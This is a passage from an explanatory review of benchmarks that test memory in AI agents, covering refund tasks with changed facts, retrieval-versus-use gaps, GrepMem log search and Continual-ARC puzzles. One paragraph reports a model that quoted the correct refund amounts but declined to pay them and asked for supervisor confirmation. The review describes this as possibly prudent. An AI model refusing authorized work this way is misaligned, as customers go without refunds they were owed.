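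For example, a customer might agree to a $40 refund in one session and ask the agent not to issue it yet. They might change the amount to $55 in a later session, then ask for "the refund we agreed" in a third. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up with a $55 refund.

A high score is evidence of memory only if the agent can't find the amount anywhere else. An automated check confirms that the amount is missing from the later session's instructions and starting database. Mishra and Mishra found a less obvious problem in early runs, where some agents issued refunds during the first session, so the later task was already complete when it began. They now count a success only if the agent makes the required change during the session being scored.

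One study tested ready-made models in 23,440 episodes. In the pilot, agents without memory scored 0.00 on tasks that depended on earlier facts, in all nine combinations of subject and difficulty. The same agents scored 0.83 to 1.00 on tasks that needed no earlier facts, so they could use the tools and understand the requests. This control serves the same purpose as the visible platform in Morris's water maze.

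With a memory, success on the easiest dependent tasks rose to between 0.55 and 1.00. The agents had the same model, tools and instructions as before, so the improvement must have come from the added memory.

The hardest tasks involve a fact that changes, as the cue does in Endless T-Maze. The table gives success rates for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in that order. In every case, the same separate model managed the summaries and the fact store.

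| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 0.90 / 0.95 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.38 / 0.37 |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.80 / 1.00 |
| Store of facts, overwritten when they change | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.90 / 0.90 |

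Searching by meaning did worst overall because it can return the old and new amounts together with no sign of which is newer. The summary and the fact store mostly avoid this by replacing the old amount when the new one arrives. Searching by meaning also gave erratic results, with GPT-4.1 mini scoring 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75 in three customer support runs with different random seeds.

In the pilot, combining the search with the fact store produced lower scores on changed facts than the fact store alone in all three subjects, apparently because the search returned the outdated values.

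### Retrieving a fact and acting on it

Mishra and Mishra checked what the memory search had returned each time. In 55 of the pilot's tasks with changed facts, the text that GPT-4.1 mini received contained the correct new value, and the agent acted on it in 30 (55%). A test that checked only whether the search had found the right value would have counted all 55 as successes.

In the other 25 cases, the agent had read the latest value, so forgetting can't explain the failures. It may not have simply ignored that value, though, because the search results often included the old one too. Transcripts show agents averaging the two, asking the user, or picking the old one. When the agent received complete transcripts in order, it nearly always used the latest value. Adding dates to the search results would be a simple test of whether the missing order caused most of the failures.

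The figure of 55% is probably a little low, because the program that searched the agent's actions for each value missed some that the agent had used. A person checked 100 cases and found seven errors, all of them missed values, typically ones the agent had used in another format.

Complete transcripts were not always enough either. In customer-support tasks that required several facts at once, agents that could see every fact succeeded only 60% of the time. They tended to act on the facts worded most like the request and leave out the rest.

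An agent may also have a good reason not to act. With complete transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.75 on changed refunds, where the three models in the table scored 1.00. It quoted the right amounts but declined to pay them and asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the increase was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. This was not a memory failure, and a real company might prefer such caution. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.00 with complete transcripts and 0.75 with the search, which suggests that the memory did cause its lower score.

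*Keep It InMind* (2026) measures the two steps separately. It inserts a personal fact into a long series of conversations and continues for 38 more sessions before asking about it, first directly and then indirectly. An indirect question might be a request for a snack recipe from a user who once mentioned a nut allergy. One judgement, made without seeing the answer, records whether the fact reached the model's context, and another records whether the answer took it into account. The designer should fix the memory system if the fact never reached the context, but better storage won't help if the fact was there and didn't affect the answer.

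Cao and colleagues found the same gap in a virtual gallery. The agent walked past 16 paintings and later had to say where a given painting had hung, or that it had never seen it. GPT-6.1 Sol's program gave clearly lower match scores to most unfamiliar paintings, but without a firm rule for using those scores, the model still named a location for 14 of the 17 it checked. In this task and a similar maze, the programs with a firm rule for rejecting weak matches rejected every unfamiliar picture.

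### Training an agent to search its own log

Off-the-shelf models may use a memory badly because nobody trained them to use one. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with five different ways of managing its history. Each copy had a context window of 32,768 tokens, trained for the same 4,000 episodes, and earned reward for correct answers.

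Their own method, GrepMem, writes everything that happens to a plain text file. When the context window fills up, the model continues from a summary, but it can search the file for words or patterns. It has to learn when to search and what to search for, but it doesn't have to decide what to store, which is the step where Wayne and colleagues thought their reward-trained agents had failed.

ContextBench tests this with streams of 33,000 to 968,000 tokens, followed by 24 questions. In KV Store, the agent must recall the exact value paired with a key. In Log Triage, it must find or count particular entries in a service log. The agent doesn't know the questions in advance, so it can't keep only what it will need. In AMA-Bench stream, the agent reads a record of another agent's work and answers questions about it. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

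| How the agent manages its history | KV Store | Log Triage | AMA-Bench stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, stops when the window is full | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 26.2% → 26.6% |
| Hides old tool results | 13.3% → 20.7% | 5.5% → 6.6% | 42.1% → 44.9% |
| Summarises | 10.9% → 13.9% | 6.6% → 6.6% | 41.7% → 45.2% |
| Summarises, keeps notes and can search old messages | 95.8% → 99.9% | 48.9% → 50.0% | 46.1% → 45.4% |
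| Summarises and can search a full log (GrepMem) | 93.9% → 97.4% | 75.0% → 95.3% | 45.8% → 46.1% |

On ContextBench, GrepMem reached 95% to 97% after training, while the methods that discard details reached at most 21%. Most of this gap existed before training, so it comes mainly from what the agent could still look up. Even a model trained to write better summaries cannot fit thousands of arbitrary values into a short one.

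Training mattered more in Log Triage, where it raised GrepMem's score by 20 points. The log was just as complete before training, so the agent must have learned to search it better or make better use of the results. GrepMem's search tool can also count matching lines, which suits this task and may account for some of its lead over the agent with notes and searchable messages.

The agent in the top row scored zero because even the shortest streams were slightly longer than the window, so it ran out of room before it could answer. The zeros therefore do not measure how well an agent performs without memory.

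On AMA-Bench stream, the full log was hardly better than a summary. Many of the questions concern causes and changes, which a summary can preserve. After training, all the methods except the one that stops scored within 1.2 points of each other. An advantage on ContextBench is therefore evidence that an agent can recover exact details, and may not carry over to work that needs only the gist.

In another test, the agents researched three questions in a row. Reinforcement learning raised GrepMem's score from 40.9% to 46.9% but lowered the summarising agent's from 45.2% to 38.1%, so the final gap is not purely a difference in memory. Yang and colleagues' error margins cover only the choice of test questions, so it's also unclear how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

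### Puzzles that return

A full log helps agents with facts. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests instead whether they keep what they have worked out, using visual puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The agents met 25 rules eight times each, often with long gaps between encounters. Each time a rule came back, the grid was new, so an agent could reuse the rule but not an old answer.

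A wrong answer costs 1 point and so does asking for an example, with up to eight of each per puzzle. Failing costs the full 16. Lenton and colleagues compared each agent with a copy whose memory they wiped before every puzzle, the comparison that most of the repeated-maze studies lacked:

share saved = (cost with memory wiped − cost with memory kept) / cost with memory wiped

The share of the budget used is a better measure here than the success rate, because the model GLM-5.3 Flash solved nearly every puzzle with or without memory. Once it had met all the rules, it used 13.6% of the budget per solved puzzle when it kept its notes and 17.5% when it lost them, a reduction of (17.5 − 13.6)/17.5 = 22%. An agent with perfect memory would have used none of the budget at that stage.

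After the 200 puzzles, the researchers froze each agent and tested it on 100 new grids that used the same rules. The table shows the share saved.

| What the agent kept | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Every example it had paid for | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| A tested program for each rule | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Weights trained by imitation | 0.57 | Not tested |

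Returning puzzles therefore took no less effort for Qwen3.5-9B with its own notes, and moderately less for GLM-5.3 Flash. The figure of 0.25 combines three runs. The paper's main comparison gives a lower figure of 0.12, with a margin of error that includes zero.

The third row is a control in which the agent automatically received its old examples again at no cost, without working out or writing down any rule. It saved more than either model did with its own notes, so a modest saving is weak evidence that an agent has remembered a rule.

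GLM-5.3 Flash had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the weak point was retrieval. The software around it displayed only six notes at a time and chose them before it had any information about which puzzle was coming, so the right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns. GPT-6 Luna, also tested in the same software, failed at an earlier step because it never marked its notes for use in later sessions.

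The agents' guidance was to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, store it and reuse it. In three software frameworks, GPT-6 Luna saved nothing measurable without this guidance and 0.62 to 0.72 with it. The frameworks could evidently support memory, but the models had not used them well without prompting.

Saving more is not necessarily better. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. An agent can also do well by just keeping its past in context. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first by learning from its context alone, with an average reward of 0.196, slightly ahead of the same model in the coding agent Claude Code, at 0.185.

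Lenton and colleagues also tested 100 puzzles whose rules were new to the agents. Notes and saved programs produced no measurable saving on these puzzles, as expected if they contain only specific rules. Qwen3.5-9B with trained weights saved 0.29. It was trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash because the researchers' attempts at reinforcement learning failed.

That saving reflects skill more than remembering a rule, and part of the skill was operating the software. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B solved 18 of the unfamiliar puzzles inside the framework and 31 in a simpler set-up without it. After training, it solved 47 to 52 inside the framework, more than in either set-up before, so it had also become better at the puzzles.
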